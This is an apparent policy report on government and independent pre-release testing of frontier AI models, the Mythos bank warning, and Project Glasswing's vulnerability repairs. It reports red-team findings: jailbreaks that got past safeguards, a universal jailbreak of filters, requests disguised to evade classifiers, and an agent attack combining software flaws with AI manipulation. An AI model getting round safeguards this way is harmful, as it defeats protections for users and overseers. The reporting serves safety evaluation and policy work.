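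CAISI tested the models on biology with multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Sonnet did worse than human experts on most of them, but with specialised software it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The o1 model performed similarly to the comparison models and also improved with such software. AISI did not publish its biology findings.

The institutes also tried to break Sonnet's safeguards. CAISI used publicly known jailbreaks, most of which worked, and AISI could routinely get past the safeguards using both public and private jailbreaks.

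The short testing period affected what the institutes could find. In the technical report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explain that staff ran trial versions of the tests and fixed problems with the prompts and software before running the full set. The institutes expected users to discover better techniques after release. The version of o1 they received also had trouble using software tools. The testers worked around this, but warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher.

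The institutes gave their findings to both companies before launch, but NIST's accounts don't mention any resulting change to either model. The technical report on Sonnet also warns against treating the results as a judgement on whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI left the institutes' results out of its own report on o1.

The public saw the Sonnet results 28 days after the model's release and the o1 results 13 days after. Testers who had started on launch day might have published much the same findings by then. The main benefit of testing before release was probably practice. Experts from the National Security Agency and CISA helped with the cyber tests of o1, so these agencies had some experience of testing unreleased models before the more capable models of 2026.

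### Repairs that followed government tests

In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic described flaws that government testers had found in their products. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) attributes "concrete security improvements" to CAISI's work with AISI. These are the best-documented cases of a company changing something because of the agreements.

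OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they were logged in. CAISI first thought that other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. Its specialists then combined the flaws with a way of manipulating the AI itself, creating an attack that worked about half the time. They told OpenAI immediately, and the company fixed the flaws within one business day.

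CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent but apparently found the flaws only after release. OpenAI says the early access helped CAISI's team understand how the system was built, and that the team later attacked the released version. The launch and the attacks both took place in July 2025, so the public probably used the product with the flaws for no more than a few weeks.

OpenAI might well have learned of the flaws without CAISI, since it tests its own products and outside researchers can examine them after release. But the attack required expertise in both conventional software security and AI, and even CAISI's team at first dismissed the flaws as harmless. An ordinary review could easily have made the same mistake and left the flaws in place for much longer. The case is good evidence for the value of expert testing and direct contact with the developer. It is weaker evidence for the value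 of access before release, because CAISI could have done the same work, perhaps a little later, if it had started on launch day.

AISI made more use of the time before launch when it tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. The testing began in May 2025, two months before ChatGPT Agent came out and three months before GPT-5. AISI attacked prototype safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked them again. The two teams met about once a week. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to fix software, change how it enforced its policies and retrain some of its filters.

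OpenAI does not give dates for these repairs, but based on the schedule, some likely came before the launches. OpenAI would probably have found some of the flaws itself, since it and other partners also spent more than 5,000 hours testing the biological safeguards. Attackers would have had more difficulty than AISI, which could read the reasoning of OpenAI's internal safety monitors and worked with the system that normally bans accounts for suspicious activity turned off. AISI judged that the safeguards were much stronger by the end.

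Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar process, in which CAISI and AISI tested several early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect and block jailbreaks. These included versions for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before those models launched. The testers found that they could get harmful requests past the filters by making certain false statements or by disguising the requests. They also developed a universal jailbreak, one that works for many kinds of harmful request. Anthropic responded to the universal jailbreak by redesigning its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness instead of blocking the single attack.

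Anthropic credits the two governments' testers jointly and says the discoveries came "both before and after deployment". It does not say which institute found which flaw or how long each repair took. The company would probably have found the simpler flaws anyway, because it pays members of the public to report weaknesses and receives many reports. It considers specialist teams better at finding complex flaws, so the universal jailbreak is the flaw most likely to have gone undetected without government help. The testers also had advantages that members of the public lacked, including access to unprotected versions of the models, internal documents and the filters' scores for each attempt.

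If testers found that jailbreak before launch, early access gave the first users a better-protected model. If they found it afterwards, the discovery shows the value of continued testing instead. Either way, the repairs protected users of the companies' own products but did not give a hospital or a bank more time to prepare for what attackers could do with the models.

### A smaller role for CAISI

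British testing has led to more of the recent repairs than American testing. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in Transformer, notes that the technical reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found some too, because the companies might be unable to mention results from classified tests. But the gap in reported findings is consistent with the difference in resources. Transformer puts CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff.

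CAISI has also lacked steady leadership. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily. The centre still had no permanent head in November. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The arrangement could help CAISI's warnings reach people with power, but critics fear it could lead staff to soften findings that the AI industry dislikes.

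No law requires companies or other parts of government to heed CAISI. A bill before the House of Representatives, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the centre's current role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Executive Order 14409 assigns the National Security Agency to decide which models count as covered frontier models.

### Evaluators inside the companies

A test shortly before launch misses any theft or damage during the weeks or months when a company's own staff were already using the model. Staff can also use the model to build the next one faster, and a test of the finished product cannot measure that speedup.

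OpenAI concluded from its work with CAISI and AISI that continuing collaboration can achieve more than one-off tests before release. Anthropic likewise found that long collaborations let outsiders learn a system well and discover more complicated flaws. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had assessed the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, separately from the two governments, according to Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*. In October 2026, Anthropic took the idea of long collaboration further by giving six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* compares these staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto the reports.

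The comparison with bank examiners is only partly right. Bank examiners work for a public authority with legal powers, whereas METR's staff are there because Anthropic invited them and have no official duty to warn a government agency about what they find.

The arrangement soon produced information that testing a single model could not have provided. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR used internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research.

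This could matter more to a government than a few weeks with a finished model. If officials had used the earlier trend to predict that models would be able to do a certain task in twelve months, they would have six months to prepare at double the pace. Outsiders might eventually notice faster progress by testing released models, but they would have trouble telling whether it came from AI assistance, more computing power or something else. The estimate is less useful for predicting economic effects, because much office work is not well specified.

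Officials and others who read the public version cannot fully check METR's estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic was reasonably concerned that publishing it could help other developers speed up. A government agency with the same access as METR might be able to see the evidence in confidence.

METR also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. On 10 November, five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic announced that it had reached its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic attributed the decision to its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not to what it had observed in current ones, though the timing suggests that METR's work may have contributed.

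OpenAI announced its own arrangements in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire will each work at OpenAI within an agreed scope. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay of a few weeks could mean that a warning about a new model is published only after the model's launch.

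## The warning to banks about Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of five of the largest American banks and warned them about the model. Anthropic had already briefed the government, so the meeting looks like the process supporters of early access have in mind. Whether the meeting helped depends on what the banks would have done if their chief executives had just read the announcement.

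### Briefings before the announcement

An Anthropic spokesperson, quoted in heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*, said the company had told senior officials about the model's offensive and defensive capabilities before any external release. Mortgage Professional America's *Powell, Bessent convene banks over AI concerns* adds that Anthropic had been in "ongoing discussions" with CISA and CAISI. None of these accounts gives the date of the first briefing. Anthropic's staff had been using the model widely for six weeks before the announcement, so officials probably had at most six weeks' notice.

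Anyone who followed the financial news also had notice of the model 12 days before the announcement, although officials knew much more about it. On 26 March an accidental leak forced Anthropic to confirm that it was testing a model more capable than any it had released, according to PYMNTS's *Feds Warn Major Banks of Anthropic Mythos Cyber Threat*. Cybersecurity shares fell the next day.

About a week before the announcement, Bessent and Vice President JD Vance held a call with the heads of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and two security companies, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (Varghese, 2026) reports that the two officials asked how secure AI models were and how to respond to cyberattacks. According to heise online, they also discussed what to do if the models came to favour attackers. TheWrap's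 *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* says a White House briefing on Mythos had made Vance more concerned. TheWrap appears to place the call later in April, but Reuters had already reported it by 10 April.

The call put advance knowledge to use, because officials could ask Anthropic's rivals how close they were to a similar model. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported on 7 April that OpenAI was finishing a comparable model for a small set of companies. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, expected other developers to catch up within 6 to 18 months.

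Bessent had other reasons to worry about the banks. An interviewer in Semafor's *Bessent* (2026) asked him about a speech in Dallas a few weeks earlier, in which he had warned that a cyber incident could disrupt banks and payment systems. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*, reports that warnings about the Federal Reserve's payment systems helped prompt Bessent's interest in AI, at a time when banks feared an outage that would stop them sending money. Some of the officials' alarm may therefore have come from the banks they later warned.

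### The meeting at the Treasury

The five chief executives were from Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon could not attend. Regulators class all the invited banks as systemically important, meaning that trouble at any one could endanger the wider financial system. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the concern was about that system and was unrelated to the administration's quarrel with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a "supply chain risk".

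Accounts differ on some details. American Banker's *Why Anthropic met with bank CEOs about AI security risks* places the meeting at the White House, with Anthropic executives present. Bloomberg places it at the Treasury, and Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) quotes Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, as saying that Bessent brought the bankers there.

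Officials also disagreed about the urgency. Hassett spoke of "a sense of urgency", while Bessent told Semafor that the press had "overdramatized" the meeting and that the bankers happened to be in town. In May he told Fox News that it was "less dramatic" than it had seemed. Both descriptions could be fair, because the bankers had come to Washington for a meeting of the Financial Services Forum, an industry group, and the Treasury added its own meeting at the last minute. Bessent also had a reason to play down the meeting. A bank can fail if its customers lose confidence in it, so public alarm about bank security could do harm even without an attack.

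Bessent and Powell made a fairly general request that the bankers be aware of the risks from Mythos and similar models and take precautions. Citing Bloomberg, heise online reports a more specific request from the government, that banks use Mythos itself to search for vulnerabilities.

### Officials who had been told but had not tried it

The Treasury could not use the model when it warned the banks about it, and was still negotiating for access two weeks later, on 21 April. Axios reported that day that the National Security Agency was using Mythos Preview and that CAISI was reportedly testing it. CISA had received briefings but could not use the model either.

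The administration was trying to change this. In mid-April the White House budget office told cabinet departments, including the Treasury, that it was setting up protections so they could begin using a version of Mythos, according to Fortune (2026). On 17 April Bessent joined a meeting between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. CISA got full access only in June. Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026) reported in July that the agency was using the model to look for flaws in government software.

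Bessent and Powell needed only a briefing to give their warning. They had to know that the model was unusually good at finding flaws and that others like it would follow. A regulator that wanted to tell banks which systems to repair first would have needed to try the model on the kinds of software banks use, or to rely on someone who had. In April, JPMorgan was better placed than the Treasury to run such tests, because Anthropic had made it a launch partner.

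### What the banks did next

Within ten days, several banks said they were working with the model. The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026) quotes Dimon saying the model "shows a lot of vulnerabilities that need to be fixed". Morgan Stanley and BNY were also testing it. TheWrap later listed Goldman Sachs, Bank of America and Citigroup among the companies with access.

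It is hard to credit the meeting with the banks' use of the model. JPMorgan had access through its partnership with Anthropic, and its chief executive missed the meeting. BNY was also testing the model, although Bloomberg does not list its chief executive among those summoned. The meeting may have helped the other banks get access or persuaded them to use the model sooner, but Anthropic might have offered it to them anyway. Knowing when each bank first received the model, and who arranged it, would help settle the question.

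Banks rarely publish how quickly they repair their software or what they spend on a particular threat, so outsiders cannot easily measure a change in either. Banks also took cyber risk seriously before the warning. Dimon said in May that it had been JPMorgan's biggest risk "for years", according to Fortune. Nitin Raina, the security chief of the consultancy Thoughtworks, told American Banker that for most financial institutions, deciding which flaws mattered and fixing them before someone used them was harder than finding them. Banks often run old systems that are difficult to patch quickly.

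The warning reached people outside the room, mostly through the press. On 15 April the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell cited the meeting in its advice to companies of all kinds, *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026). The firm recommended faster patching, closer checks on software suppliers, tighter control over who can use a system, and better detection of intruders, and acknowledged that none of this was new. The meeting gave security staff a better argument for a larger budget, which may have been its most useful effect, but nobody has shown how many of them got the increase.

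In a letter of 3 June published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, complained that Bessent had "merely convened a meeting" and asked Anthropic for access. At the same time, regulators were pressing on with a rule, proposed in October 2025, that would narrow what counts as an "unsafe or unsound" banking practice and limit examiners to acting on weaknesses likely to cause material financial harm. Warren argued that a flaw that had been discovered but not yet exploited might not meet that test, and Mythos was finding flaws of this kind.

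Warren has long opposed the administration's banking policy, and the rule was not a response to Mythos. Her objection still deserves an answer, because Bessent told Semafor in April that both the probability and the severity of cyber risk had increased. If early knowledge of the model had changed policy as well as discussion, this rule was an obvious place for the change to appear. According to Warren, the regulators had not changed course by June.

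### Finance ministries and central banks abroad

Canada's finance ministry and central bank met the country's bank executives on 10 April to discuss cybersecurity, including Mythos. The Bank of England planned a similar meeting with banks and insurers. The following week, finance ministers and central bankers gathered in Washington for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Mythos dominated their discussions, The Irish Times reports, though they had expected to talk about the Middle East, private credit and government debt.

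Few of them could judge the threat for themselves. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, said regulators would have to evaluate it quickly. He could at least draw on AISI's tests. Some European regulators said they had been left with little information because most of them had not been able to test the model. François-Louis Michaud, head of the European Banking Authority, said his agency's response was "a process that is starting", though he said it had already been hiring cyber specialists. A senior executive at a large European bank said it was too early to know whether Anthropic's claims were true and that the bank was asking to see the model.

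The European Commission was also talking to Anthropic about models not yet available in Europe, according to Fortune. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said she knew of no governance framework for such cases.

These authorities called their banks together without having access to the model, but they could not check Anthropic's claims. European banks also lacked access, so they could not search their own systems with the model while several American competitors were doing so. Using the model would probably have helped a European bank more than an earlier warning.

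### How much the advance notice was worth

The warning partly depended on advance knowledge. OODA Loop's *Powell, Bessent discussed Anthropic’s Mythos AI cyber threat with major U.S. banks*, relaying a CNBC report, says the bankers were at a dinner early in the week when they received the invitation to the Treasury. The meeting was on a Tuesday. If the dinner was on Monday, the Treasury sent the invitation before Anthropic's announcement and must have relied on the earlier briefings.

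As a rough comparison, Canadian officials met their banks on Friday 10 April, three days after American officials met theirs. If the Canadians had no special notice, the Americans gained about three days from theirs. The gain could have been larger, because news of the American meeting broke on 9 April and may have led the Canadians to meet sooner.

Starting repairs three days earlier would have made little difference. Suppose the meeting led banks to start fixing flaws on 7 April instead of 10 April, and that attackers could first use a model of this class 60 days after the announcement, roughly when Anthropic released Fable 5. Using the formula from the worked example above, total exposure falls from 9.6 days to 8.9 with quick repair (τ = 40 days), and from about 150 days to 148 with slow repair (τ = 200 days). Nearly all the benefit comes from Anthropic's decision to hold the model back.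 If it had released the model to everyone on 7 April, exposure would have been 40 days with quick repair and 200 days with slow repair, even if banks had started repairs that day.

The value of early access therefore depends largely on who made that decision. Hassett told Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". If so, the briefings gave the government a chance to secure two months of protection, and early access was very valuable. In Graham's account, officials had no such role. He told Axios that Anthropic had never formally planned to make this version generally available, and that it chose the limited launch after feedback from a smaller group of users. Graham was closer to the decision and gave his explanation first. Anthropic would probably have held the model back without being asked, although official concern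 may have made it more cautious about when to widen access.

Officials could also have made better use of their advance notice. About a week before the announcement, Bessent knew enough to question technology executives, but he and Powell didn't warn the bank chiefs until the day itself. An earlier warning would have risked a leak and could have moved bank shares, as the March leak had moved the shares of security companies. But Anthropic had briefed some companies in advance, and JPMorgan must have known about the model before it became a launch partner. A confidential warning at the end of March would have given the other large banks an extra week, and it would have been more useful if it had come with access to the model.

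### Should such meetings follow a procedure?

The Treasury held another meeting on 7 April, a planned discussion with banks, insurers, technology companies and regulators about the productivity gains AI might bring. It published a two-page summary of that meeting, U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026), but no similar summary of the warning about Mythos.

Ovais Rehman Shah, a master's student at Cornell Law School, criticises the meeting in *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, published on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's online forum. Rehman Shah writes that it produced "no rules, no written record, and no public statement". The Treasury did comment publicly after Bloomberg broke the story, when a spokesperson told PYMNTS that the meeting was meant to start a coordinated approach to AI and that more would follow. But the comment did not include what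 the warning had been or what banks should do about it.

The missing record could matter in court. Directors of companies incorporated in Delaware must make a good-faith effort to monitor serious risks and respond to warning signs, and federal rules require public companies to disclose material cyber risks. The Federal Trade Commission can also pursue firms whose security is unreasonable given what they know, but it is a less likely threat here because the law exempts banks themselves from its enforcement. If hackers later broke into one of the five banks, shareholders could argue that the country's two most senior financial officials had warned its chief executive in person. Without a record, neither side could easily prove what the officials had said.

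Rehman Shah wants the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, two other bank regulators and CISA to issue joint guidance with four parts:

- It would describe the conditions that justify a meeting. These include a credible assessment that a model is far better than earlier tools at finding or exploiting flaws, evidence that it works on software the institutions use, and a judgement that ordinary supervision is not enough.
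- It would say which institutions must send their chief executives.
- The agencies would have to send those institutions a written summary by a set deadline, which could remain confidential.
- Each institution would have to pass the summary to its board's risk committee, document its response and include the findings in its regular cyber risk assessments.

Agencies have reasons to avoid written records. Opponents in a lawsuit can demand them, and a record can commit an agency to treating the next case the same way. Bankers may also speak more freely about their own weaknesses when nobody is taking notes, which matters because Bessent said he wanted their thoughts as well as their attention. Agencies can also act faster without having to document their case. If the Treasury had needed proof that Mythos worked on the banks' own software before calling the meeting, it might have waited weeks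 for access to the model. Rehman Shah anticipates this problem and would let agencies call a meeting even when the conditions are not met.

The written summary is the strongest part of the proposal because it takes almost no time. Officials can speak to bankers on Tuesday and send them a page of confidential notes on Thursday. The people who repair a bank's software were not at the meeting, and the notes would give them a more accurate account than a chief executive's memory of the conversation. Later evaluators would also have a dated record of what officials knew and what they asked for.

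The procedure would do less for smaller banks. Its minimum list of participants covers systemically important banks, other financial institutions that regulators consider critical, and major energy and healthcare organisations. Community banks would still be left out, as they were on 7 April. They lost little information then, since they could read Anthropic's announcement the same day, but they had no comparable way to search their systems with the model. Participants in the Treasury's other meeting had noted that cost and access to data particularly constrain smaller firms. CISA, which offers banks free scans for weaknesses, had lost about a third of its staff.

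Government policy may have made it harder for such banks to catch up. TheWrap reported in May that the administration had asked Anthropic to pause expanding access to Mythos, after unauthorised users had reached the model through an outside supplier. Small banks buy much of their software from other companies, so their best protection probably came from suppliers that had the model and could fix a product for all their customers at once.

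## What software defenders fixed with a head start: Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, the day American officials warned the banks, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing. It gave Claude Mythos Preview to organisations that make or run widely used software, so that they could fix that software before attackers had a similar model. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the Linux Foundation (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Targets Rising Cyber Threats From Advanced AI Models*). According to the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic also committed $100 million in free use of its models and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

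Project Glasswing has produced more detailed figures than any other case of early access. Anthropic publishes running totals of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. It also publishes how many of these flaws it has reported and how many of those have patches. An outside company has checked these totals, and Mozilla has released its own record of repairs to the Firefox browser.

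The figures measure what a head start did for defenders. They are much weaker evidence about early access for governments, because Anthropic chose who received the model. CISA did not get full access until two months after the launch, when many of the repairs described below were already complete.

### Who got the model first

Anthropic started with about 50 partners, chosen because many other organisations depend on their software. A repair at Microsoft or Apple also protects customers outside the project. Organisations that were not chosen had to wait. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) objects that one company was deciding which infrastructure to defend first. He argues that if it overlooked the software of a hospital or power grid, the mistake would harm people who had no say in the decision.

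Power, water and healthcare organisations were poorly represented in the first group. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it extended the project on 2 June to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including many from these industries. It estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. Because the new partners had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model, and Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public about a week after the expansion, some of the most critical organisations had a week's head start at best.

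American officials had some influence over the pace of the expansion. The administration reportedly asked Anthropic in May to pause it, and Anthropic says it worked closely with the government before going ahead in June. Executive Order 14409, which provides for a federal clearinghouse for software flaws, also came only in June.

### One flaw from discovery to installation

wolfSSL is an open-source library that encrypts internet connections. Manufacturers build it into routers, sensors and industrial equipment, and Hackread's *wolfSSL Vulnerability Hits IoT, Routers and Military Systems, Update to 5.9.1 Now* puts the number of devices and apps that use it at about 5 billion. Mythos Preview discovered that wolfSSL could accept forged certificates, the digital documents that prove a website's identity. An attacker could have used one to set up a fake bank website that an affected device would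 treat as genuine.

Anthropic logged the flaw on 26 March, 12 days before it announced the project, according to its public record *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl*. Its staff checked the finding and reported it privately to the people who maintain wolfSSL's code. The maintainers replied the same day and released a patch on 8 April, 13 days after the report. In the release notes, which Openwall (2026) carried on its security mailing list, they rated the flaw critical and urged users of affected versions to update. As of 21 April, CISA had recorded no attacks that used the flaw, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-5194* (2026).

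Up to this point, coordinated disclosure had worked as intended. But the patch was only a new version of the library. Each manufacturer still had to build it into its products, test it and send it to devices that may rarely receive updates. Manufacturers had about two months to do this before the release of Fable 5. The flaw affected only versions with certain features switched on, so fewer than 5 billion devices were exposed. Anthropic tracks each flaw only until the maintainers release a patch, so its records do not show how many devices received this patch.

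Many website owners clearly failed to install a patch for a critical flaw in Ghost, a program for publishing websites. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-69D8H6RP · tryghost/ghost* shows that the company reported the flaw on 15 February and that Ghost's maintainers released the patch the next day. Claude had found this flaw too, but nine days before Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview widely. Intertec Systems' *CVE-2026-26980 Ghost Exploited to Hijack 700+ Sites for ClickFix Attacks* (2026) dates the first attacks on sites without the patch to 7 May, which was 80 days after its release. ThaiCERT's *Critical SQL Injection Vulnerability in Ghost CMS Exploited to Inject Malicious Scripts* (2026) cites researchers who identified more than 700 affected domains, including some belonging to universities and security companies.

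Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a model speeds this up by giving Mythos Preview 18 recent security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs code from websites. The model turned eight of them into working attacks on the engine, the first in just under an hour. These fixes had typically been visible in Firefox's public code for 19 days before users received them. The model also built eight complete attacks from 21 Windows patches, at an average cost of about $2,000. Xiao and colleagues estimate that it would have finished all eight before computers on Microsoft's managed update service received the patches.

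These results strengthen the case for a head start. In April and May, most attackers did not have Mythos Preview, and the best public model in the Firefox test produced only two attacks, even with its safeguards off. People who installed patches in those months were protected while attackers were still fairly slow. Once attackers have a model of this class, users will have perhaps a few hours to install each new patch safely.

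### Companies that repaired their own code

Mozilla made the best-documented repairs. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws that the model had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. It bases these ratings on how the program crashes, so a high rating does not mean that Mozilla had a working attack. An attacker usually needs to combine several such flaws to take control of the browser.

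Mozilla fixed between 20 and 30 security flaws in a typical month of 2025. It fixed 60 to 70 in both February and March 2026, then 423 in April. Mythos Preview found most of the flaws fixed in April, including the 271 in Firefox 150 and roughly a third of another 111 that Mozilla discovered internally. Other models, older techniques and outside researchers found the remaining 115 or so, which is still more than four times the usual monthly number in 2025.

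Mozilla was also unusually well prepared. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the older Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in Firefox, 14 of them high severity, in two weeks early in the year. Mozilla then built a system in which a model searches one part of the code at a time and writes a test to prove each suspected flaw is real. The system removes duplicates and passes the rest to engineers. When Mythos Preview arrived, Mozilla only had to swap it in.

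Without early access, Mozilla would have kept using the public models and found more flaws with them, so the April figures probably overstate what the new model added. Mozilla would also have had to wait until June for a model of the same class. Early access let it fix many of these flaws well over a month sooner, when attackers would have had more trouble finding and exploiting them.

The other partners have published less. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report of 22 May, says the roughly 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic does not say how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed, but it reports that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained over five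 times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

Companies have an advantage when they repair their own code because they can assign paid engineers who already know it, and they don't have to convince an outsider that a flaw is real or negotiate over when to publish it. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, whereas many open-source projects rely on a few volunteers. Customers using Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code, and Anthropic attributes their speed to the same advantage. That total also shows how much companies could do without early access, although Anthropic doesn't say how many flaws they found or how severe they were.

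### The queue in open-source software

Anthropic had meanwhile used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May it had found 23,019 suspected flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security companies, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but rated only 1,094 (62.4%) high or critical.

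Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, of which they had patched 75 (14%). It had yet to report another 827 confirmed serious flaws. Before reporting a flaw, reviewers reproduce it, reassess its severity, check whether a fix already exists and write a detailed account. This care is worthwhile because AI tools had already flooded maintainers with reports of flaws that did not exist. Even so, some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reporting.

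Anthropic says serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only patched flaws, so it leaves out the 86% that were still unpatched and is likely to rise as maintainers deal with harder cases.

On 2 November, Anthropic (2026) published newer totals for flaws of every severity. The table compares them with the May totals, which Coopersmith (2026) quotes in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The November totals include flaws found by other Claude models.

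| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws with a known patch | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported flaws without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, but the number still unpatched tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three.

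In May, Anthropic attributed the low number of patches partly to timing. Its disclosure policy normally gives maintainers 90 days before Anthropic publishes a flaw, and many had only recently received their reports. By November, those 90 days had passed for all 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, maintainers had patched only 39% of them after more than five months.

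The repair time (τ) here would be at least about 330 days, compared with the 200 days that the worked example above treated as slow. At that pace, a 60-day head start would let maintainers patch at most 17% of the flaws before general release, and some users would take longer still to install the patches.

Maintainers are probably patching flaws somewhat faster than this. Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release without announcing them, and some of its reports are wrong, since it sent 3,225 of the 5,087 without independent review. Maintainers also seem to fix the worst flaws first. By May, they had patched 14% of the serious ones and about 2% of the rest.

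Fixing vulnerabilities took much longer than finding them, yet the project provided $100 million in credits for using the models and only $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Partners can also use the model to write patches, and Anthropic said in June that it would shift its support towards repair. But maintainers need time to understand and test patches, and free use of a model replaces only part of that time.

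### An outside audit

Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of each finding it has reported or plans to report. It first publishes a digital fingerprint of the finding and adds the details once disclosure is safe, so outsiders can check that it did not change its claim. In September, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck compared the ledger with Anthropic's published totals. VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities, so it benefits when customers doubt the free figures from AI companies.

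Anthropic was then claiming 26,153 findings. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 2,736 in the ledger, 202 of them marked as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard of running totals listed 421 patched flaws. There was a similar mismatch in June, when VulnCheck found only 27 fixed flaws in the ledger although Anthropic reported 88 security advisories.

The mismatch may be due to a delay, since Anthropic had updated the ledger in only two large batches and it could have lagged behind the dashboard. But the ledger exists so that outsiders can check the company's claims, so the two need to agree. Either number is a small share of the findings, with 202 being 0.8% of the total and 421 being 1.6%.

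Garrity also found that Anthropic had withdrawn 245 entries, more than it had marked as fixed, and questioned the company's claim that over 90% of reviewed findings were real. That figure covers only findings reviewed by security companies, and some of the withdrawn entries may have come from reports that did not go through this review. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Exaggerated ratings could waste a head start, because maintainers with limited time need to know which flaws to fix first.

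In 18 cases, a patch already existed by the time Anthropic reported the flaw. Others had apparently found these flaws independently while Anthropic's reports were waiting, and attackers could do the same.

### Did attacks fall?

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), published in July, counted 495 flaws whose first known attacks came in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months. The median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. But attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, roughly as many as in earlier periods.

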